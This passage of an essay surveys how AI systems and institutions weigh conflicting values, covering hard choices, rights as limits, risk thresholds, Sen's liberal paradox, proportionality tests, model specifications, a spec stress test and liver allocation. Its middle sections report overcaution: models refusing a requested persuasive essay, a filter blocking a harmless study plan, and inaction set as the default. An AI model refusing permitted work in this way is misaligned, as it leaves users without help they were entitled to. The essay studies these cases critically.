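
The models rank Open and Private differently, and they still do when Private is slightly improved to Private+. A large improvement ends the disagreement, because a privacy score of 90 puts Private ahead under both weights. The system therefore passes the small-improvement test, even though every model in it is an optimiser. This means the obstacle is reliance on a single ranking rather than optimisation itself.

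Wang has not tested this proposal, and somebody must still decide which weights are permissible. If the range were 0.4 to 0.6, the last design would score 60 at a weight of 0.6, against 64 for Open, and the choice would be hard again. The boundary is also implausibly sharp. With the original range, the choice is hard if Private scores 88 for privacy but settled if it scores 89.

The calculation cannot show why a choice is hard, either. A company that believed in one correct weight, somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55, would get the same table. Wang stresses that not knowing the correct weight is different from there being no correct weight. But this also means a company could use the method to find close cases without first deciding whether Chang, Broome or the epistemicists are right.

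Language models complicate Wang's argument because they can readily describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that such a model is playing the part of a decision-maker and has no stake in the holiday it recommends. This matters less when a model acts as an agent and books the flight, since the user goes to Lisbon whether or not the model has a stake in the trip. Wang also argues, more convincingly, that a model's behaviour cannot show whether it has recognised an incommensurable choice. A model that picks each option half the time may be uncertain or may treat the options as equal.

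*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let people and language models leave moral dilemmas undecided by choosing responses such as "I need more information". People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced. The study warns that a system that doesn't hesitate in such cases can convey more confidence than human decision-makers express. Declining to choose doesn't show that people found the options incommensurable, since they may have been unsure or unwilling to take responsibility.

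### Handing hard choices to people

Chang proposes building machines that detect hard choices and pass them to people. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng's report on a talk Chang gave in February 2025, describes two ways people can respond to a hard choice. They can commit to an option by putting themselves behind some feature of it, which Chang believes gives them a new reason to choose it. Or they can drift, intentionally taking an option without committing to it. A machine might predict what somebody would commit to, but Chang holds that the new reason exists only if the person makes the commitment.

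Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project led by Chang to build such systems. In recruitment, the program would apply the employer's criteria and flag when two candidates were on a par. The hiring committee would then decide which values mattered most, and that decision would change how the program assessed later candidates. The team was also developing an app to guide people through personal decisions. The project was planned for one year and used simplified "toy" models, so it would provide little evidence about large systems.

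Choosing for people without consulting them raises a concern about autonomy, even if both options are reasonable. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be a good one, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. The concern applies most clearly to decisions about a person's own life, but a company that commits to openness also chooses for its users, some of whom might have committed to privacy.

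Wang objects that a self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Older software has made decisions for people for decades without detecting hard choices, and Wang says Chang does not explain why AI must detect them. Wang's own explanation is that AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised, which makes an old problem more serious. Finally, Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, but Wang denies that current AI systems respond to reasons at all.

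When there is no time to ask, a machine could choose at random. Wang also considers letting the machine resolve hard choices itself, but to do this as people do, it would have to revise its own objectives, which might make it harder to control and understand. Some people may prefer to leave certain decisions to an autonomous machine because nobody is then clearly responsible for the outcome. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that this is sometimes welcome.

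The objection about speed is decisive for a car in traffic but not for choices that a company makes once. The company can take months to choose between Private and Open. A committee can't review each of a million posts a day, but it can choose the threshold. One study of liver allocation similarly left the choice of policy to the people responsible for it. The drawback is that the system then applies one fixed rule to every post, including pairs of cases that a person would have found hard to rank.

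Goodman proposes a similar division of labour for fairness. He argues that some conceptions of fairness are on a par, so people must commit to one before engineers can build it into a system. He may overstate how often the choice is hard. In Loi and Heitz's examples, calibration mattered for recommending films and equal error rates mattered for parole, so specifying what a score is for can settle some of these disputes. Calculating the errors more precisely will not settle the disputes that remain.

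## Do rights and fixed limits avoid the trade-off?

If nobody can find the correct weight for a value, a designer might remove it from the sum and set a limit on it instead. The company that required 50 points of privacy did this, but it could as easily have required 40 or 60, and the limit's multiplier showed how much each further point would reduce the rest of the sum. People who defend rights usually mean something firmer, that it is wrong to do certain things to a person even if the total would be higher.

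### Side constraints, trumps and strict priority

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, A may not kill B even if doing so is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. Someone whose aim was to minimise murders would kill B. Nozick called that aim a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it.

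Suppose a mob of users will drive three people off a social network unless the company suspends a fourth, Nadia, whose harmless posts enraged them. A program that minimises the number of people silenced will suspend Nadia, because one is fewer than three. A program with a side constraint against silencing innocent users will not. Adding "few rights violations" to an objective function is therefore different from respecting rights. (Nozick was thinking of physical force, and would presumably have let a company remove whatever it liked from its own site, but the structure carries over.)

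Nozick's reason is that people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now and benefits later, but if the company suspends Nadia, she is harmed and three other people benefit. The wrongly blocked mask-makers could make the same objection to the expected-cost rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that a utilitarian can accept that people are separate and still think it rational to reduce total harm, whoever suffers it. Nozick also needs the premise that losses and gains can be balanced only within one life. He left open whether side constraints hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

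Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), called rights "political trumps held by individuals". He held that a person has a right to something when a collective goal is not a good enough reason to deny it to them. He thought a government could still override a right in order to protect other people's rights, prevent a catastrophe, or perhaps obtain a clear and major public benefit. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, reads Dworkin more strictly, as saying that nobody may ever infringe a right for the general benefit.

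Dworkin also argued that rights need to override calculations of total welfare because these normally include external preferences, which are preferences about what other people should have or do. If many users want a religious minority's posts hidden, a program that maximises satisfaction will count their hostility as a reason to hide the posts. A right to speak prevents this. A designer could instead exclude external preferences from the calculation, but they are hard to identify from clicks and ratings alone.

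John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) puts its principles in a strict order, which Rawls called lexical. Equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, speech and the vote, come before fair opportunity and the distribution of income. A basic liberty can be restricted only for the sake of another liberty, not for economic gain. Rawls applied this ordering to a short list of liberties, and only in societies where conditions are good enough for people to exercise them.

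### When limits collide

Each limit removes some options, and several limits together may remove all of them. Suppose a law gave defendants a right to equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. If base rates differed between groups, a program with imperfect predictions could obey this law only by flagging nobody.

That exception explains why Nozick's rights rarely conflict. They only forbid things, so a person can respect all of them at once by doing nothing. A social network that removed no posts would never silence an innocent speaker. But if the target of a death threat has a right to protection, doing nothing infringes that right. Dowding and van Hees (2003) examine three formal theories of rights in *The Construction of Rights* and suggest that people's rights cannot in general all be satisfied together.

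Rawls expected liberties to conflict and accepted limits on one for the sake of the whole system of liberties. For example, rules of debate restrict when people may speak so that everyone can be heard. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that harder conflicts require a judgement about which liberty matters more, and Rawls later revised the principle. Giving liberties strict priority therefore doesn't remove the need to weigh them against each other, but it does rule out weighing them against other goals. On Rawls's view, a government could restrict speech to protect voters from intimidation but not to raise national income.

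### How much risk is too much?

Moderation programs do not know for certain which posts are innocent, and companies do not know which records will leak. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what an absolute prohibition requires when an action has only some probability of breaking it. There are three natural answers:

- **Tolerate no risk.** Almost every action has some chance of breaking the prohibition, so almost everything is forbidden. A court that must never punish an innocent person could not convict anyone.
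- **Forbid only certain violations.** Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition almost never applies.
- **Set a threshold.** The prohibition applies only above some level of risk, such as 1%.

The threshold is the most practical answer, but it has the odd effect of forbidding some combinations of actions that are each allowed. Suppose a company may not run more than a 1% risk of exposing a customer's medical records. It plans two data releases, each with an independent 0.9% risk. Either release is acceptable on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8%, so the company may not do both. A statistics office avoids this by setting one privacy budget for all its tables, so whether it may publish a table depends on what else it publishes.

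Somebody also has to choose the threshold. If a social network tolerates a 0.1% chance that a post it removes is innocent, it acts as if a wrongful removal were 999 times as bad as leaving up a harmful post. It may still wrongly remove up to 1,000 posts for every million it removes, and it will leave up a post that is 99% likely to be a death threat. If it tolerates a higher risk of wrongful removal for death threats than for insults, it is weighing speech against harm again.

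Defenders of strict priority have answered part of this. Smith describes a doctor choosing between three medicines that would all cure a fatal disease, but with chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. If death counts as infinitely bad, so does any chance of it, and the three medicines are equally bad, which is absurd. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* pioneered the remedy of recording deaths and lesser harms on separate scales and comparing the risk of death first. The doctor then gives the third medicine. The theory ignores risks below some negligible level so that tiny risks don't decide everything.

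Ignoring small risks brings back the problem of the two releases, because many negligible risks can add up to a large one. To solve this, Smith (2024) measures a risk by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how probable it is, and applies this measure to the right not to be put at risk in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. On this measure, two risks together are no greater than the larger of them, so negligible risks never add up. The drawback is that a company with enough customers could ignore a kind of freak accident that was almost sure to happen to one of them.

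Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer the problem by basing constraints on the status of individual people. If Alice's records are in the first release and Ben's are in the second, each faces a 0.9% risk, and the company respects both their rights. Neither of them can complain about the 1.8% risk that at least one of them will be harmed. If Alice's records are in both releases, her own risk is 1.8% and she can complain. This works well for two people, but a company with 100 million customers could expose each of them to a 0.9% risk and expect to harm 900,000 people without exceeding anyone's limit.

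### Is a limit just a hidden price?

The best reply is that a limit expresses what people owe to a person, which is different from a price even if an economist can calculate what the limit costs. If advertisers double their offer for Alice's medical records, a company that has put a price on her privacy may sell them. A company that respects her right will still refuse, even though the limit now costs it twice as much.

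The two also differ in what happens afterwards. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* distinguishes infringing a right, which means crossing a boundary without permission, from violating it, which means doing so without conclusive justification. Lightly striking a person to save millions of lives would infringe their right without violating it. On this view, a hospital that shares a patient's records to stop an epidemic may be justified and still owe the patient an explanation.

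Compensation is a harder case. Lawyers distinguish property rules, under which others need the holder's consent to take something, from liability rules, under which they may take it if they pay for the loss. Nozick at one point allowed people to cross some boundaries if they paid compensation, but he also wrote that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means". His worry applies to fines. A company that pays £5 for each leaked record may treat leaks as a cost of doing business, in which case the right only puts a price on them.

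Respect can also come in degrees. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse, other things equal, when the killer took a higher risk of killing an innocent person, because taking the higher risk shows more disrespect for the victim and undermines their security more. A threshold might mark the point where a company becomes disrespectfully careless with Alice's records. But carelessness depends partly on the reason for taking the risk. A 0.9% risk may be acceptable for a hospital that needs the records to treat patients but outrageous for an advertiser selling shoes.

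Benefits therefore affect where it is reasonable to set a limit, so fixed limits do not avoid the trade-off altogether, but they do change when people make it. A designer who forbids the program to silence innocent users has to consider the drawbacks in advance, and the program cannot override that decision whenever suspending Nadia would raise its score.

### The book that one man wants nobody to read

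Rights can also conflict with what everyone wants. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives the example of two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude had to.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
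|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen asked for two things. Minimal liberty means that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options that is their own business. Unanimity, also called the Pareto principle, means that if everybody prefers one option to another, society should rank it higher. The two together produce a cycle:

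1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it".
2. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers not to, so "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by unanimity "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it".

In Sen's example of Prude and Lewd, another option beats whatever society picks. Sen proved that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences, always identify a best option, and respect both minimal liberty and unanimity. Liberty and unanimity conflict only for some sets of preferences. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book and nobody would object.

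The theorem matters for any program that maximises a weighted sum of people's satisfaction. If the weights are positive, the program will never select "Lewd reads it", because both men prefer "Prude reads it". It must therefore override one man's choice about his own reading, either by giving the book to Prude, who does not want to read it, or by keeping it from Lewd, who does. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two men's joint first preference is for Prude to read the book, so Sen objects that the Pareto principle endorses an illiberal result.

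Nozick proposes keeping rights out of the ranking. People exercise their rights first, and society chooses among the options that remain. Each man decides about his own reading, so Lewd reads the book and Prude does not. This outcome goes against a unanimous preference, because both men would have preferred Prude to read it instead of Lewd. They could agree that Prude will read it and Lewd will not, but each would be tempted to cheat, and enforcing the agreement would require policing what people read.

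Dworkin's argument makes this loss easier to accept. The men agree only because of their external preferences, and a liberal may think that Lewd's wish to shock Prude deserves no weight. But a rule that ignored every external preference would also ignore a person's wish for a sick friend to recover.

Another possible way out is to leave some options unranked. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proves that leaving one comparison open cannot resolve a cycle of this kind. Suppose society ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", and "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", but has no view on whether "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it". By transitivity, "Prude reads it" still beats "nobody reads it". At least two of the three comparisons must stay open, and Eckersley thinks that a machine with such gaps has no ideal way to choose.

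### Weighing rights in court

Many constitutional courts weigh rights openly. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2024) describes a conception in which rights are important reasons that often, but not always, decide a debate. Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere apply this idea through a proportionality test. They typically ask whether a law that limits a right has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a less restrictive law would achieve it equally well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the right. Douek sees platforms moving towards similar reasoning.

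The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy set out the best-known theory of the test in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985, English translation 2002). Alexy holds that constitutional principles are "optimization requirements", which people must fulfil as far as the facts and competing principles allow. On this view, looking for a less restrictive law means looking for a Pareto improvement. If another law could protect the public just as well with less surveillance, the present law is like ranking D in the feed example. Only the test's last question requires a court to choose between points on the frontier.

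For that question, Alexy proposes a weight formula:

*W*ᵢⱼ = (*I*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ) / (*I*ⱼ × *W*ⱼ × *R*ⱼ)

Here *i* is the principle that the law restricts and *j* is the one it serves. *I*ᵢ is how seriously the law interferes with *i*, and *I*ⱼ is how seriously *j* would be impaired without the law. Each is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ are the principles' abstract weights, which cancel if they are equal. *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ measure how reliable the evidence is, with 1 if it is certain, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if not evidently false. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the law stands if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the legislature may decide.

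Suppose a law makes messaging companies scan private messages for threats. The interference with privacy is serious and certain. The danger to safety is also serious, but it is only plausible that scanning would reduce it. With equal abstract weights, the result is (4 × 1)/(4 × 1/2) = 2, so privacy prevails. If better evidence made the benefit certain, the result would be 1 and the legislature could choose. If the law covered only public posts, the interference would be light. With the original evidence, the result would then be 1/2 and the law would stand.

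Critics say that nobody can measure the quantities the formula uses. Jürgen Habermas argued that judges have no rational standard for such weighing, and that rights lose their special force once judges treat them as values to balance against others. In a 1988 case about interstate commerce, the American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing unlike interests to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in 2009 that the language of balancing hides the moral reasoning that judges should set out. Alexy replies that people can give reasons for calling an interference light or serious, and that the constitution provides a common point of view from which to compare the two sides.

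Alexy's reply works when both sides have the same abstract weight and equally reliable evidence. The formula then only compares two grades, and any numbers in the right order would give the same verdict. The objection is much stronger when the evidence differs. Suppose a law's interference with privacy would be serious but is only plausible, while the danger to safety is moderate and certain. On Alexy's scale the result is (4 × 1/2)/(2 × 1) = 1, a tie. If "serious" counted as 3 instead of 4, the result would be 0.75 and the law would stand. Even good reasons for calling the interference serious don't establish that a serious interference is exactly twice as bad as a moderate one.

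## What does a language model do when its stated values conflict?

Language models weigh privacy against safety in private conversations, and nobody reviews most of these choices. Developers therefore write model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the Model Spec of 29 October 2026. A user who once told the model that she was pregnant asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy, because information that belongs in a private answer may not belong in an email. This case is easy because an ordinary message loses nothing by leaving the pregnancy out. It would be harder if she asked for the most persuasive possible request to skip a work trip.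 Mentioning the pregnancy would help her case, but she may not want her colleagues to know. The model should probably ask her, as the Spec recommends when something is sensitive or unclear. If it doesn't ask, its training will determine whether it protects her privacy or makes the request more persuasive.

### From principles to training

Developers can apply written principles through the pairwise comparisons described earlier. A grader (a person or another language model) picks the answer that better fits the principles. The reward model, a program that learns to predict these picks, then gives each answer a single score that combines all the principles. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

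Suppose the principles don't cover the message about the trip, and graders prefer the draft that mentions the pregnancy in 70 of 100 comparisons. A standard reward model is trained on the assumption that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)), where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are their scores. It matches the graders' preferences if it scores the draft that mentions the pregnancy ln(70/30), or about 0.85, higher than the other. A language model that maximised this score would reveal the pregnancy every time, although the graders rejected that draft in 30 comparisons. Developers often also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which preserves some variety. The graders would have implicitly set the weight given to privacy, perhaps without noticing that they were setting a policy.

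A model can also fail to follow a clear principle. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training may lag behind a change to the specification, or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training covers every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour.

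### What specifications rank

In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sorted instructions into five levels of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then those from users. Guidelines come last, and the model may set them aside if the context suggests the user would want it to. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new versions and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

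The chain of command ranks sources of instructions, and values only indirectly. OpenAI gives a value strict priority by protecting it with a root rule, or allows it to be overridden by leaving it as a guideline. A user can therefore get the model to insult them, but not to help them build a bomb. According to Mowshowitz, the new text puts more emphasis on using root rules to prevent the exposure of private personal information, which strengthens the protection of privacy without specifying how much privacy weighs against other values.

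When two principles have the same authority, the chain of command does not determine which should win. OpenAI settles some of these conflicts in the text of the Spec. For example, when a kind answer would be false, warmth conflicts with honesty, and the Spec lets the model be polite but forbids white lies. For conflicts between two root rules, the 2025 version made inaction the default. This is predictable, but if someone asks for help identifying a stalker, refusing protects the suspect's privacy and leaves the person asking in danger.

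The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values, any two of which can conflict: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes attention to everyone the model's work affects.

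One of the new passages concerns a conflict within autonomy, in which a user wants to send an angry email that they may regret. Sending it respects the user's current choice, while holding it back might respect what they would endorse on reflection. OpenAI wants the model to raise the likely consequences and help the user think, but not to act on its prediction of their later view as if they had already decided. This seems a sensible answer to the charge of paternalism, though an angry user may find even the warning paternalistic.

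Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The colleague message example is open to this criticism, and would be more informative if the pregnancy were relevant to the message.

Anthropic relies less than OpenAI on rules of action. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's approach with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model. A developer taking Anthropic's approach tries to train a model that cares about the woman's privacy and purposes and can work out what to do, instead of writing a rule for her email. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

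### Three hundred thousand dilemmas

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of these gaps in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found Claude expressing in real conversations, then had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. In further versions, the user favoured one of the two values. In one request, somebody due to address a board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

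Zhang and colleagues selected about 300,000 sufficiently varied requests from more than 410,000 and gave them to twelve models: five from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, and one each from Google and xAI. A language model then scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. The standard deviation would be 1.5 if, for example, half the models scored 6 and the other half 3. Most of the models gave widely different answers to more than 70,000 requests.

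The researchers then checked OpenAI's five models against its Spec, the only detailed specification public at the time. Three language models acted as graders, and an answer failed if most of them judged it non-compliant or ambiguous. These are the results for samples of 1,000 scenarios:

| Scenarios | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
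| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The five OpenAI models all failed in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios and 0.7% of low-disagreement ones. Zhang and colleagues think this points to faults in the Spec, because if the text allowed a clear answer, five very different responses should usually include at least one acceptable one. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a difficult request could cause both disagreement and failure even under a clear rule.

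The Spec told models to assume that users had good intentions, but also to avoid helping with dangerous activities. When a request had both legitimate and dangerous uses and the Spec didn't list the danger, a model broke one of these principles whether it helped or refused.

In another example, expression conflicts with accuracy. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say this broke the Spec's rules that no topic is off limits and that the model should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. In the Spec's own example, the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. A defender of the refusal could reply that a business plan for cigarettes need not contain anything false, while the essay would probably mislead its readers. But students and debaters have good reasons to ask for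 the best case for a view they reject, and a model can write one without endorsing it.

Answers that all passed grading sometimes differed greatly in how much they helped the user. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some then suggested other ways to stay safe, while others offered no further help. The graders accepted both kinds of answer, so training that checked only compliance would not have favoured the more useful one.

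The graders often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, OpenAI's o3 35.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. On average, two graders agreed about 72% of the time, but two graders who each flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time. The reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 means that the graders covered about 42% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. If one grader's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%.

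Many of the disputes were about what the Spec meant. In one, a parent asked for a homeschooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one that contained no false statements. o3 judged that this complied with the Spec, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. If these graders had supplied the training signal, the choice of grader would have determined how much weight the parent's autonomy received relative to the children's education.

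The models also differed in the values they emphasised where the text left room for interpretation. Claude models tended to emphasise ethical responsibility, Gemini models to emphasise emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok to emphasise efficiency. Claude 4 Opus identified these differences by looking for values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others, so the differences are relative to this group and depend on one model's reading. Some refusals also came from outside the model. For example, a separate safety filter on Claude 4 Opus blocked a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan.

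The researchers designed the scenarios to be hard, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. One of the graders, o3, was also among the models under test. Developers have since replaced the models, and OpenAI has rewritten the Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI reported broad improvement in its own compliance tests, but acknowledged that a small part of it came from judging older models by newer policies. The problem of conflicting principles is not specific to these models, but its present size may be quite different.

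### Reading priorities inside the model

We can tell from a model's answer which value it favoured, but only after it has written the answer. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked instead at activations, the lists of numbers that a model calculates as it processes text. They studied five small models whose inner workings can be inspected, using 379 requests that put pairs of values in conflict. They usually instructed the model which value to put first. Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value. The margin was the difference between the two scores.

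Che and Wu gave each value a number, called its loading, on a shared axis. In the simplest version of their method, the predicted margin between two values is the difference in their loadings multiplied by the model's current position on the axis. Suppose the loadings are 0.3 for privacy, 0.1 for honesty and −0.6 for helpfulness, and a request puts the model at 2. The predicted margin is (0.3 + 0.6) × 2 = 1.8 for privacy over helpfulness and (0.3 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.4 for privacy over honesty. At a position of −2, both predictions would reverse. The predicted ranking of values therefore depends on the request as well as the loadings.

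This allows predictions about a pair of values without any examples of that pair. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, such predictions averaged 0.69 to 0.81 across the five models. They worked best when one of the two values was helpfulness or autonomy, and less well for conflicts among protective values such as honesty, fairness and privacy. When Che and Wu used only ten pairs to learn the loadings, they got the order of privacy and fairness wrong in two models, apparently because only one of those pairs involved privacy. Knowing how a model trades privacy against autonomy may therefore reveal little about how it trades privacy against fairness.

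When Che and Wu had examples of a given pair of values, they could often predict which value would lose before the model began to respond. For three pairs, including privacy and autonomy, the average score in three of the models was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a program that saw only the text. A company could use such a prediction to send a risky request to a person.

Che and Wu also changed the outcome by pushing one model's activations along the axis. On eight pairs, pushing one way and then the other changed the margin by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Random pushes changed it by 3.2 on average, though some had large effects. Stronger pushes made the answers less coherent. This steering gives a developer something like an adjustable weight inside the model, but the developer still has to decide where to set it. Che and Wu wrote the requests themselves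 and used small models, so the method may work differently in the much larger models most people use.

### The form of the question

A model's measured priorities also depend on how it is asked. Che and Wu reversed the instruction about which value came first while keeping the request the same. For three of their value pairs, knowing which value the instruction favoured was almost enough to predict the outcome. When they applied what they had learned from these instructions to requests that stated no priority, their predictions before the model's first word scored 0.73 to 0.79, somewhat below their earlier scores. The program that saw only the text did no better than chance. Part of the internal signal therefore remains when the wording changes, but a test that always states a priority is an imperfect guide to what the model does when none is stated. Che and Wu also cite Tang and colleagues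 (2026), who describe models' value preferences as dependent on context.

The scoring method also matters. Zhang and colleagues say that asking a language model directly for a number often gives inconsistent results, so they had the model first write out a range of possible answers, from one extreme to the other, and then match each real answer to the closest one.

Some sensitivity to wording is deliberate. Under the new Spec, users can explicitly ask for a one-sided case, but the model should not flatter them by taking the side it guesses they favour. Two users with the same opinions can therefore get different answers if only one asks for a partisan essay. A test that counted every such difference as inconsistency would penalise a model for following its instructions.

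### Detailed rules or judgement?

One argument for detailed rules is accountability. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules lets people tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or a policy. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people outside the company could not debate which requests the model should refuse, because the model would make all those decisions. A more intelligent model would still need rules, because intelligence does not determine how much one value should count against another.

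But rules cannot cover every conflict. The 3,307 values in the stress test form about 5.5 million pairs, and each pair can conflict in many ways. A complete ranking would settle every pair, but a model following it could never give up even a little of a higher value to gain a great deal of a lower one. Adding exceptions makes the ranking more reasonable but could also introduce new contradictions.

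Judgement can adapt to details that no author foresaw, such as whether the woman's manager already knows she is pregnant. But it is harder to check. If the model reveals the pregnancy in one email and conceals it in another, an observer cannot easily tell whether it is responding to the circumstances or being inconsistent. A model with poor judgement may also defend either choice fluently.

OpenAI combines the two approaches. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. This division seems right where a mistake would be severe and the forbidden act is easy to recognise. It works less well for privacy, where the same sentence can be harmless in one message and a serious breach in another.

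OpenAI's own standard for a good rule is that one reader can write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking it, apart from judgement calls at the margins. In the stress test, pairs of graders disagreed about more than a quarter of the answers. The scenarios were unusually hard, but developers most need clear rules in hard cases. Adding examples of close calls would probably help more than adding principles, because the examples would show how much of one value OpenAI is willing to give up for another.

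## How can designers make a trade-off visible before a system is released?

To decide close calls in advance, designers need to know what each choice would do. For many systems, they can work this out before release, and the allocation of donated livers in the United States is a well-documented example. When a donor dies, a program ranks the patients waiting for a liver, and their hospitals get the offer in that order. If the program always put the sickest patient in the country first, more livers would reach people who were about to die. The livers would also travel farther, which costs money and can damage the organ.

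### From values to measures

Value sensitive design, which the information scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, starts with the people a system affects. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. Transplant staff use the liver ranking and patients do not, so a design team that interviewed only users would miss the patients, who have the most to lose. The team asks both groups what they value, works out where those values conflict, and examines how technical features help or hinder each value.

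Parent and Caplan (2017), in *Fair is fair*, describe the grievance behind the debate over liver allocation in the United States. The country had 11 regions, and each gave priority to its own sickest patients. Some regions had far more livers for their patients than others, so the sickest people there got transplants much sooner and were much less likely to die. The values at stake include saving lives, fairness between places and careful use of resources.

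A program cannot measure fairness, privacy, autonomy or freedom of expression directly, so designers have to translate them into requirements that can be measured. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy to make this translation explicit. Values are at the top, norms (goals and limits for action) are in the middle, and measurable design requirements are at the bottom. Each step down is a judgement that someone could dispute. In one of van de Poel's examples, the value of animal welfare leads to the norm that hens should have enough living space, which leads to a minimum floor area per hen.

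Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared liver policies on a range of measures. Some of them fit into a hierarchy like this:

| Value | Norm | Measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives | As few patients as possible should die | Deaths before and after transplant | How long survivors live, and patients whom no hospital put on the list |
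| Fairness between places | Patients' chances should not depend on where they live | How much areas differ in how sick patients are when they get a liver | Differences within an area |
| Careful use of resources | Livers should travel no farther than necessary | Average distance and time, and the share of livers flown | Strain on staff |

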